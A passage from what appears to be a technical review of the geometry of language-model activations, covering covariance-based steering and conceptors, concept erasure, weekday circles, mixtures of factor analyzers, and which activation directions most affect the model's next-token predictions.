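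Razdan and Balamurugan studied this problem for the complement of a conceptor, I − C, which is meant to suppress a behaviour. Their map is

h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

where m is the mean activation on answers that show the behaviour and C is a conceptor computed from the covariance around that mean. The map measures how far an activation lies from m, filters that deviation, and multiplies the result by β. Along an axis with variance λ, the deviation changes by a factor of

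β(1 − c) = β / (1 + α²λ)

The aperture α was 0.05 and the gain β was 2, both taken from Postmus and Abreu's work on GPT-J. With these values, the factor is below 1 only if λ is above 400. The largest c in the 21 conceptors was 0.17, which corresponds to a variance of about 82, so the map stretched deviations in every direction to at least 1.66 times their size, although it was designed around shrinking. In Llama-3.1-8B, no variance exceeded about 0.8, so the filter did almost nothing.

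To isolate the effect of the matrix, Razdan and Balamurugan removed C and kept everything else:

h′ = m + β(h − m)

With β = 2, this control moves each activation directly away from m, doubling its distance. It still uses the centre of the behaviour's cloud, but not its shape. On new activations, the matrix changed the result by 0.09% to 7.8% of the distance the control moved them.

They then generated 480 pairs of answers, one with the full map and one with the control, using the same question and random seed within each pair. The pairs covered three models and four behaviours: flattery, hallucination, optimism and apathy. An automated judge scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The average difference in score between the full map and the control ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points across the twelve combinations of model and behaviour, and every 95% interval included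 zero.

The matrix changed the text of the answer in 285 of the 480 pairs, because a tiny change can alter one token, and every later token depends on it. But these changes did not consistently reduce the behaviour.

The experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect, since one interval for hallucination ran from −9 to 13 points. The judges were also not entirely reliable. On a small subset about flattery in the smallest model, one judge scored the full map 18 points above the control and another scored it 10 points below. Both were language models, and Razdan and Balamurugan did not check them against human ratings.

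A larger aperture would give the matrix more influence. The table shows what happened to the map as the aperture increased and the gain stayed at 2. The last column compares the matrix's contribution with how far the control moves the activations.

| Aperture α | Smallest factor along any axis | Maps that shrink any direction | Contribution of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.66 | 0 of 21 | 0.1–7.8% |
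| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0 of 21 | 0.4–24.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 4 of 21 | 1.5–55.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 14 of 21 | 8.2–93.6% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 21 of 21 | 53.0–129.9% |

Razdan and Balamurugan generated the matched answers only at 0.05, so their result applies to the complement at one aperture and one gain, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It shows that a conceptor can be part of a successful method and contribute almost nothing to it. It does not show that the shape of a cloud is useless for steering. Nor does it show that Postmus and Abreu's improvements came from the centre, since their map used C itself and did not subtract the mean. The control takes little compute and would also suit the other maps described here.

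### Suppressing a behaviour and erasing it

New linear probes can still detect a behaviour after this kind of filtering, but LEACE, which uses the covariance matrix, cut their balanced accuracy to 66.3%. Razdan and Balamurugan compared LEACE with an older method, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. After 20 deletions, the probes still scored 66.9%, and the average squared change to the activations was about seven times as large as with LEACE.

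The covariance matrix helped here, because it let LEACE remove as much linear information with one direction as the older method did with 20. But Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate answers from the erased activations. A model's behaviour could change while a probe can still detect the concept, or stay the same after the probe fails, so their test does not show whether LEACE would steer better than the filter.

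They generated answers with steering vectors that take covariance into account. One was the linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, rescaled to the same length as the difference of means, δ. It gave a better combination of suppression and coherence than δ in only 2 of 21 cases. Another vector pointed in the direction in which the behaviour's cloud varied most relative to the clouds of the other behaviours. It did better than δ in 1 of 14 cases. The discriminant's poor results are unsurprising, since it is a direction for reading activations rather than moving them.

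### Cleaning a steering vector

Xenos and colleagues steer by adding a vector, but they use the cloud's covariance to decide which parts of the vector to keep. The difference of means picks up anything that distinguishes the examples of a concept from other text. If most of the examples of formal writing are about law, for instance, the vector will contain both formality and law.

Their method starts from many concepts at once. It takes the mean activation of each concept and averages these means to get a grand mean. The starting vector δ_t for a target concept runs from the grand mean to the target's own mean. Then, for each concept c, the method computes the second-moment matrix of its activations around the grand mean:

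S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

This matrix is large in a direction if the concept's cloud varies a lot there or if its centre lies far from the grand mean. The method subtracts the average matrix of the other concepts from the target's:

A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

The weight r controls how strongly the other concepts count against a direction. The eigenvectors of A with the k largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the target spreads most compared with the others. The final steering vector is the projection of δ_t onto the subspace spanned by those k directions.

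In two dimensions, let the first number track the concept and the second track the topic. Suppose δ_t is (3, 5), so more of it comes from topic than from the concept. Within the target's cloud, the variances are 1 and 5 and the covariance is zero. The other concepts have an average spread of 2 in the first number and 400 in the second, because their texts cover many topics. With r = 1, the two matrices are

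| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| S_t, first number | 10 | 15 |
| S_t, second number | 15 | 30 |
| A, first number | 8 | 15 |
| A, second number | 15 | −370 |

The leading eigenvector of A is close to (1, 0.04). Projecting δ_t onto it gives about (3.2, 0.1), which keeps the concept and removes nearly all of the topic. The method works without anyone specifying which direction represents topic, because the other concepts vary a lot in that direction.

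Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting a topic in the training examples. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards specific subjects, and built two sets of examples for each. One set had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. For the skewed set, the cosine similarity between the starting vector δ_t and the planted topic was 0.85, and the projection reduced it to 0.07. The unprojected vector's AxBench score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set, while the projected vector scored 0.543 with the skewed set. Deleting the topic direction using the true topic labels gave 0.583, so the projection did nearly as well without the labels.

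In the main comparison, the method beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks in all three models. The benchmarks covered truthfulness, personality traits, emotions and, in AxBench, specific subjects. The table shows the AxBench scores, which run from 0 to 2 and combine how well an answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
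|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Best of the six other steering methods | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Prompting the model for the concept still worked best on AxBench, but steering beat prompting on the other three benchmarks. The effect of steering also faded less over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the projected vector and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. In a separate study, 23 people rated 296 AxBench answers without knowing which method had produced them. They ranked five methods in the same order as the automated judge did.

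Xenos and colleagues also tested the same centre with and without the projection, the kind of comparison that Razdan and Balamurugan recommend. On AxBench, the projection raised the score of the ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36, and that of the vector from the grand mean by 0.17 to 0.19. The second gain is the better estimate of what the covariance adds, because it starts from the better centre.

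Much of that gain depends on tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, while the unprojected vector has no such settings. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the method's AxBench scores were 0.14 to 0.19 lower, about as much as the projection had added. They chose the per-concept settings by cross-validation but combined the votes from all the folds, so the prompts used for scoring also helped select the settings. AxBench has only ten instructions per concept, and some of the benefit of tuning may not carry over to new ones. The results on truthfulness barely depended on tuning.

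The projection helped a great deal in the planted-topic test, which suggests that it is most useful when the examples are skewed towards one topic and there is a large unwanted component to remove. Razdan and Balamurugan tried a related cleaning step, removing ten directions shared by all seven behaviours from each steering vector, and found no consistent improvement. Their examples came in pairs that asked the same question under opposite instructions, so subtracting the means had already cancelled most differences in topic.

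## When one ellipsoid is not enough

Clouds with very different shapes can have the same ellipsoid. Researchers have found rings, curves and separate clusters in the activations of language models, but a single ellipsoid does not show these shapes. Covering the cloud with many small ellipsoids, each with its own centre, recovers some of this structure.

### Rings and separate clusters

Suppose the points of a cloud lie evenly around a ring of radius r, each at (r cos θ, r sin θ) for some angle θ. Around a full circle, cos²θ and sin²θ both average ½, and cos θ sin θ averages zero, so the covariance matrix is (r²/2)I. The covariance ellipse with c = 1 is a circle of radius r/√2, or about 0.71r, and contains no points. The centre of the ring has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although the nearest point is a distance r away.

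A round Gaussian cloud with a variance of r²/2 in each direction has the same covariance matrix as the ring, and so do seven points at the corners of a regular heptagon. The covariance matrix alone therefore cannot distinguish these three clouds. A high-dimensional Gaussian cloud also has a hollow centre, but a plot of it along any two axes is densest in the middle, whereas a plot of the ring is empty there.

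Separate clusters cause a similar problem. Suppose two equally common Gaussian clusters have centres at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each with a variance of 1 in every direction. Together they have a variance of 26 horizontally and 1 vertically, which gives one long ellipse centred on (0, 0). A single Gaussian with this mean and covariance would be densest at (0, 0), but the cloud is about 134,000 times denser at the centre of either cluster than it is there. A steering method that moved activations halfway from one cluster to the other would leave them in this nearly empty region.

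### Why the covariance matrix cannot identify features

Researchers often want to separate the features that a network combines in each activation, such as language, topic or tense. The covariance matrix does not contain enough information to do this. Whitening turns it into the identity matrix I, and any rotation Q then leaves it unchanged, because QIQᵀ = I. Every set of perpendicular axes therefore fits the whitened covariance equally well.

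An ellipsoid misses the structure of the earlier cloud of two crossing lines, made of points (x, x) and (x, −x). The cloud's covariance matrix is already I, and we can think of its two diagonals as features that never occur together. Along either coordinate axis, the values follow a bell curve and their average fourth power is 3. Along either diagonal, half the values are zero and the rest are more spread out, so the average fourth power is 6. The variance is 1 in all these directions, so we need the fourth power to distinguish the diagonals from the axes.

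Independent component analysis uses this kind of information. It whitens the cloud and then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as different from bell curves as possible. If the cloud is Gaussian, it looks the same after every rotation, so the method cannot pick one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead writes each activation as a sum of directions from a large list, and its training penalises using many of them at once. For the crossing lines, this penalty favours the diagonals, because they need only one direction per point while the coordinate axes need two. Unlike the principal axes of a covariance matrix, an SAE's directions can outnumber the dimensions of the space and need not be perpendicular.

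### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A Gaussian cloud is always reducible, because its principal axes split it into independent parts. An ellipsoid therefore cannot fully describe an irreducible feature.

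"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared on the second and third principal axes. The first axis measured how strongly the feature was active, which set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

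Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use their circles to calculate. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they answered 31 and 29 of 49 correctly, respectively, and did better with months. Engels and colleagues replaced the circular part of the starting day's activation with the point for another day, and everything else with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a circle in the cloud does not show that a model can calculate with it.

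The weekdays might be points on a continuous ring, with times such as Monday evening in the gaps, or just seven clusters arranged in a circle. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but argue for seven clusters. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3° around the circle, although neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the time of day the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a separate direction for time of day changed the prediction by 1.1 to 1.8 hours.

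Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. Activations moved inwards from one of the days rather than around the ring. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

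In ordinary web text, the hole in the ring is hard to see. Activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter were round and Gaussian, the centre of the ring would still be about half as dense as the centres of the weekdays. When the researchers put all seven weekdays after the same text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared, because the preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together.

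### Curves, clusters and irregular neighbourhoods

Language models also represent quantities along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model tracks the number of characters already in the line, and its activations for successive counts lie along a curve in a few dimensions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Along the first three principal axes of the average activations for each count, two coordinates rotate while the third rises almost steadily, as in a helix. Like the spiral of positional vectors, this curve is one-dimensional, but its ellipsoid has three long axes.

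Xingyu Cai and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that the word vectors of models such as BERT and GPT-2 form separate clusters, and that the vectors look much less anisotropic once each cluster's mean is subtracted. This supports the earlier suggestion that clusters account for some of the ellipsoid's long axes.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors in a model's input table, one per token, lie on a smooth surface. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows in proportion to rᵈ. Plotting the logarithm of this number against the logarithm of r therefore gives a straight line with slope d. A sudden change in slope means that the surface is not smooth there or bends very sharply. In GPT-2, 68 of 50,257 tokens failed this test, as did between 33 and 54 tokens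 in each of the three other models.

These counts are not far above what chance could produce. The test uses a significance level of 0.001, so without a correction for multiple tests, about 50 of GPT-2's tokens would fail by chance. But the smallest p-value in each model is below one in a million even after that correction, so chance can't explain every failure. A single genuine failure rules out a smooth surface for the whole table. We can infer little about deeper layers from this, because these vectors are table entries rather than activations. Bernas and colleagues cite the result as a reason to assume smooth surfaces only within small neighbourhoods.

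### Why most directions look Gaussian

Plotting a cloud along a few directions is a weak test of whether it is Gaussian. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1984 that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look close to a bell curve, even when the data are not Gaussian. Suppose a cloud consists of 4,096 independent features at right angles to one another. Each is active in 1% of inputs, and its values follow a bell curve when it is active. If the values along each direction are scaled to a variance of 1, their average fourth power is 300 along a feature's own direction, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Along a random direction, which mixes all the features, it is about 3.2.

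A cloud made of sparse features could therefore produce the nearly bell-shaped coordinates that Cao and colleagues found after subtracting the mean. Massive activations are clearer evidence of heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest are near 1, the average fourth power of the centred and scaled values is nearly 100.

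### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) covers a cloud with many small ellipsoids. Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described the method in 1996. It treats each activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

To produce x, the model picks a region k with probability πₖ and starts from its centre μₖ. It then draws a few numbers z from standard bell curves and multiplies them by Wₖ, whose columns are the region's own directions of variation. Finally it adds independent noise ε to each coordinate. If the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ, shared by all regions, then the covariance of region k is

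Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

This is the low-rank-plus-diagonal model from earlier, applied to each region separately. Rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves Cₖ unchanged, so only the space they span has a definite meaning, not the individual columns.

To assign an activation to a region, we compute the posterior probability that the region produced it:

P(k | x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Here N is the Gaussian density, which falls as the Mahalanobis distance from the region's centre rises. At a given Mahalanobis distance, the density is lower for a larger ellipsoid. Suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0), with variances of 16 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region B has its centre at (6, 0), with a variance of 1 in both directions. The point (3, 0) is equally far from both centres in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0.75 from A and 3 from B. If the regions are equally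 common, the posterior probability that the point belongs to A is 94%.

In thousands of dimensions, the choice is rarely close. If two regions of equal weight and size differ by an average of just 0.01 per dimension in squared Mahalanobis distance, then over 4,096 dimensions the nearer one is about 800 million times more probable. An MFA therefore usually describes an activation using one region. The description consists of the centre and an offset, which is the part of the deviation that the region's directions explain:

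x ≈ μₖ + WₖWₖᵀ(WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹(x − μₖ)

If the noise is equal in every coordinate, the matrix that multiplies x − μₖ is a conceptor, with WₖWₖᵀ in place of R. The MFA is then a collection of small conceptors, each centred on its own region.

### Regions in Llama and Gemma

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted MFAs to the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers per model. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations from the Pile. With 32,000 regions, there are about 3,100 activations per region, which would be too few for a full covariance matrix in Llama's 4,096 dimensions but is reasonable for ten directions.

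Some regions were narrow. One contained uses of the token "National", and its directions separated sports leagues, government committees and historic registers. Other regions were broad, such as one for film and fiction genres. Using more regions made a larger share of them narrow, especially in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000 of them.

Related regions often lay close together. In a sample of 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, a language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen regions in place of neighbours would show how much of the agreement comes from closeness.

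Shafran and colleagues also measured how accurately the regions reproduce new activations. The table gives the mean squared error. The last column is for K-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest of 32,000 centres.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | Centres only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
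| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The paper states that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but the MFA with 32,000 regions had lower error than the SAEs at two of the four layers. At most layers, the MFA's error was about a quarter to a third lower than the error from using centres alone. About 70% of the squared error therefore remained, so ten directions miss most of the variation within a region.

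### Locating information in an activation

Localisation experiments test whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Researchers replace that part with its counterpart from another prompt and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In the RAVEL tests, the information is the continent, language or country of a place. In MCQA, it is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

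The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the SAE and MFA scores, a mask trained on labelled examples selects which components to replace. DBM uses such a mask without an SAE or MFA. DAS learns a suitable subspace directly from labelled examples, and PCA uses the principal axes of one covariance matrix.

| Model and test | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
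| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE in all eight tests, but it had an advantage. Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training prompts, while the SAEs were general-purpose.

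They repeated the Gemma tests using only the centres, to find out whether the centres or the directions carried the information. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39. In terms of the law of total covariance, the spread between regions carries the information about places, but much of the information about the correct option's position is in the spread within regions.

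They also tried a single factor analyzer, which is one ellipsoid with a limited number of directions. On RAVEL it matched the MFA. On MCQA it scored only about 35 in both models, which they interpret as evidence that harder tasks need local regions. But PCA also uses one ellipsoid, and it scored 77.9 and 74.3 on MCQA, ahead of the MFA on Llama. The single factor analyzer had only as many directions as one region of the MFA, at most 50, so its low score may reflect too few directions rather than too few regions.

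### Steering towards a region

To steer with an MFA, Shafran and colleagues moved each activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βμₖ

They tried 15 steering strengths for each of 250 centres or SAE features per layer, and had the model continue "I think that". A language model rated how well the text expressed the target concept and how fluent it was, and they used the best combined score for each centre or feature. The median score for MFA centres was about twice that for SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. MFA centres also beat the difference of means in most settings. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labelled examples, did better than all three.

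This comparison does not test the shape of the regions, because the formula contains only their centres. The methods also did not have to express the same concepts. The judge compared each text with a description of the centre or feature used to produce it, and a broad theme such as films may be easier to express than a specific SAE feature. On Gemma, the MFA's text was also less fluent than the SAEs', with scores of about 0.84 to 0.90 compared with 0.97 to 1.00.

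The steering operation also mattered. In a separate test on Gemma, adding the centres instead of moving towards them cut the MFA's average score from 0.24 to 0.12. SAE features did slightly better with addition, at 0.195 compared with 0.177. A centre is a location, so adding it to an activation that is far from zero does not necessarily bring it closer to the region.

### Regions or directions

How the model combines information determines whether local regions or global directions describe a cloud better. If different properties add up, directions give a shorter description. Ten independent yes-or-no properties need only ten directions, but giving each combination its own region would take 1,024 regions. The weekday results support this view, because the preceding text moves all seven days together, and an MFA with one region per day would have to learn the same directions for context seven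 times.

Regions work better than directions when a concept occupies a location or a curve. Two directions can span the plane of a ring, but most points on the ring need both. Engels and colleagues argue that the penalty on active directions makes an SAE learn many directions around the ring instead. Someone then has to work out which directions belong together. An MFA can cover a ring closely with eight ellipses, each about ten times as long as it is wide, but it does not record that they form a ring or what order they come in.

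A description with fewer parts may also be easier to understand. Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and measured the share of each description that was interpretable, weighting the parts by their length. This share averaged 96% for the MFA and 29% for SAEs, but the tests differed. For an SAE, each active feature's published description had to relate to the text. For the MFA's offset, people judged whether the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours in the region but not with the most distant points.

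With 32,000 regions, the centres and directions for Llama require about 1.4 billion numbers, compared with 8.4 million for a single covariance matrix. Using more regions reduced the reconstruction error but did not consistently improve steering, perhaps because the extra regions mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones. Starting training from random centres rather than K-means centres led to a worse fit and left the final centres closer together.

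Giving every region ten directions is also a compromise. Robinson and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions around each token in Mistral 7B's input table. At short distances, their estimate was below 9 for a quarter of tokens and above 220 for another quarter. If activations vary as much, ten directions would be too many in some regions and far too few in others.

An MFA also covers only the kinds of text it was trained on. It still assigns an unfamiliar activation to some region, even if none fits, and reconstructs it badly. The reconstruction error could in principle serve as a warning, but Chen and colleagues' safety tests showed that a mixture is not always better than one ellipsoid at recognising unusual inputs.

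## Whether the directions of largest spread matter to the model

Ellipsoids describe how activations vary, but not how later layers use that variation, whether we cover the cloud with one ellipsoid or with thousands. The output can depend entirely on a direction along which the activations vary little, and not at all on one along which they vary widely.

Suppose a layer produces two uncorrelated numbers, a and b, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The model then scores two possible next tokens as b and −b, and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The cloud's longest axis lies along a and holds 99% of the variance, but changing a never changes the output. Keeping only that axis would discard b, the only number that affects the output.

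### Pushing activations

In a real model, many layers lie between an activation and the output, so researchers have to measure which directions matter. They run the model on a text and record its next-token probabilities, p. Then they run it again on the same text, add a small vector to the activations at one layer, and record the new probabilities, q. The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence,

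D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is large when q gives a low probability to tokens that were likely under p. In the example, both tokens have a probability of 0.5 when a and b are zero. Raising b to 1 changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, a KL divergence of 0.43. Raising a to 1, or to 100, gives a KL divergence of zero.

The result also depends on the length of each push. Equal-length pushes measure how sensitive the output is to each direction. But activations may vary much more along one axis than another, so a push that stays within the normal range on one axis can go far outside it on another. Scaling each push to the standard deviation along its axis measures how much the cloud's ordinary variation affects the output.

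The two can rank directions differently. Suppose we change the scores to b + 0.2a and −(b + 0.2a), so that the output now depends weakly on a.

| Size of push | KL divergence from pushing a | KL divergence from pushing b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 along either axis | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| One-tenth of the axis's standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.005 |

By the first measure, b matters 25 times as much as a. By the second, a matters four times as much as b.

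For a small push δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀKδ, where K is a matrix of sensitivities. If we draw small pushes at random with the same shape as the cloud, so that their covariance matrix is ε²Σ, the average KL divergence is

½ε² (λ₁k₁ + λ₂k₂ + …)

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis and kᵢ is the output's sensitivity to that axis. Each axis therefore contributes its variance times its sensitivity. The ellipsoid gives us the λᵢ but not the kᵢ.

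A direction can also matter to the model even when small pushes along it have little effect. In a model with RMSNorm, pushing a residual vector along its own direction changes only its length, and the next normalisation layer removes the change. If a cloud lies far from zero, its mean points in nearly the same direction as every vector in it, so a small push along the mean may do little. Yet removing the mean from Phi-2's activations changed the model's predictions substantially.

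### The directions that change the prediction

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, calculate the sensitivity matrix directly as

K = JᵀFJ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

J contains the rate at which each token's score changes with each activation coordinate. F converts changes in the scores into KL divergence. In the first version of the example, raising b by 1 changes the two scores by 1 and −1. When both tokens have probability 0.5, every entry of F is 0.25 or −0.25, and the sensitivity to b is 1. A push of 0.1 along b should give a KL divergence of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, which matches the table.

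K also defines an ellipsoid, the set of all pushes to an activation that change the prediction by the same amount. It is long in directions where the output hardly changes and short where the output is sensitive. The cloud's ellipsoid describes how activations spread, while K's describes how far a particular activation can move before the prediction changes by that amount. Whether the directions of largest spread matter depends on how the two ellipsoids are aligned.

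Mudarisov and colleagues tested ten language models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters on three collections of text. At each layer, they identified the most sensitive directions and compared pushes along them with equally long pushes at right angles to them. At almost every layer, pushes along the sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The participation ratio of K rose with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions, so a small set of directions accounted for most of the sensitivity.

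Some of this follows from the definitions. The leading eigenvectors of K are the directions in which a small push changes the prediction most, so they should have the larger effect in any model. The size of the gap and the small number of directions are more informative, but they may also have simpler causes. When a model splits its probability between only two tokens, F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so K has only one sensitive direction, regardless of the layers. A small number of sensitive directions for one prediction may therefore partly reflect a small number of plausible next tokens, and another prediction could depend on different directions.

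Each push also changes the vectors of all the tokens up to the prediction, not just one token's vector. If a prediction comes after 300 tokens, a random push puts only about 0.3% of its squared length on the last token's vector, which the model uses to make the prediction. Near the output, the other tokens have few layers left to influence that vector. So the widening gap could partly reflect which tokens matter, rather than which directions matter within a token's vector.

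K predicted the KL divergence well for moderate pushes in random directions, but the changes from very small pushes were hard to distinguish from numerical noise. K was much worse at predicting the model's loss on the actual next token, which depended mainly on the slope of the loss. A large sensitivity means a push changes the prediction a lot, but the change can make the prediction better or worse.

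None of these experiments compares the sensitive directions with the principal axes of the activation cloud, or scales the pushes to the cloud's spread. They support the claim that predictions depend on few directions, but the cloud could be wide along those directions, narrow along them, or a mixture. We could find out by calculating kᵢ for every principal axis and plotting it against λᵢ. If the sensitivities were about equal, the widest axes would contribute the most to the output because activations vary most along them.

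Some evidence suggests that wide directions can matter. In Shafran and colleagues' localisation tests, a single factor analyzer was enough to find the information about places that the model used in its answers. But they had fitted it to prompts about many places. In a cloud of activations from ordinary text, the same information might account for very little of the spread.

### Concepts in low-variance directions

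Acharya and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion while testing the causal inner product. They collected pairs of words that differ in one of 27 concepts, such as male versus female or present versus past tense. They ran each word on its own through 17 models. For each model and concept, they computed a concept vector, the difference between the mean last-layer activations of the two groups of words. They then measured how each concept vector was distributed over the axes of the vocabulary's covariance matrix, Σ_V.

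One way to measure where a concept vector lies is to add axes, starting from the widest, until they contain half of the vector's squared length. On average, the axes needed held 93% of the vocabulary's variance, compared with 76% for a random direction, so concept vectors lie disproportionately along the narrow axes. The difference was clear in 14 of the 17 models, close to zero in the two Llama 3.2 models, and reversed in OLMoE.

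Subtracting two means cancels whatever the paired words have in common, which could automatically remove the wide directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with SAE features and linear probes. Their score is negative when a vector leans toward the narrow axes, and it was negative for both methods. But random directions also get negative scores, because the widest half of the axes always holds at least half of the variance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185 and random directions −0.175, so the probes add little evidence in that model.

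The bigger limitation is that the variance here is measured across the vocabulary table, not the activations. Acharya and colleagues note that the activation covariance may have a different structure. Their axes are more closely related to K than to the activation cloud. At the last layer, if we ignore the final normalisation, K equals the covariance matrix of the vocabulary vectors, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. If every token were equally likely, pushing the activation in a direction where the vocabulary vectors vary little would hardly change the prediction. Real predictions favour a few tokens, so the paper's axes match those of K only roughly.

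This helps explain the results of their steering test. They split each concept vector into components along the widest 10% of the vocabulary axes, the narrowest 10% and the rest. They then added one component at a time at four layers and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on ten Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Steering strength | Rise from the widest axes | Rise from the narrowest axes |
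|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

The wide component did more damage in the first three models, as we would expect if the output is more sensitive to it. The differences in the last two were not statistically significant. Acharya and colleagues chose the strengths after seeing the full range of results, so the sizes of the differences are less reliable than their signs.

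They propose that models encode grammar in the wide directions and meaning in the narrow ones. They tested this by training probes to recognise parts of speech from either the widest or the narrowest 10% of axes. Probes on the widest axes were more accurate in six of eight models, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and they were less accurate in the two Qwen2.5 models. Probes on either set were right 51–64% of the time, compared with 78–86% for probes on all axes, so grammatical information is spread across the whole space. Their own concepts also fit the proposal poorly. Sixteen of the 27 concern grammar or word forms, and the ten verb concepts favoured narrow axes about as much as the concepts of meaning did.

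### Wide directions during training

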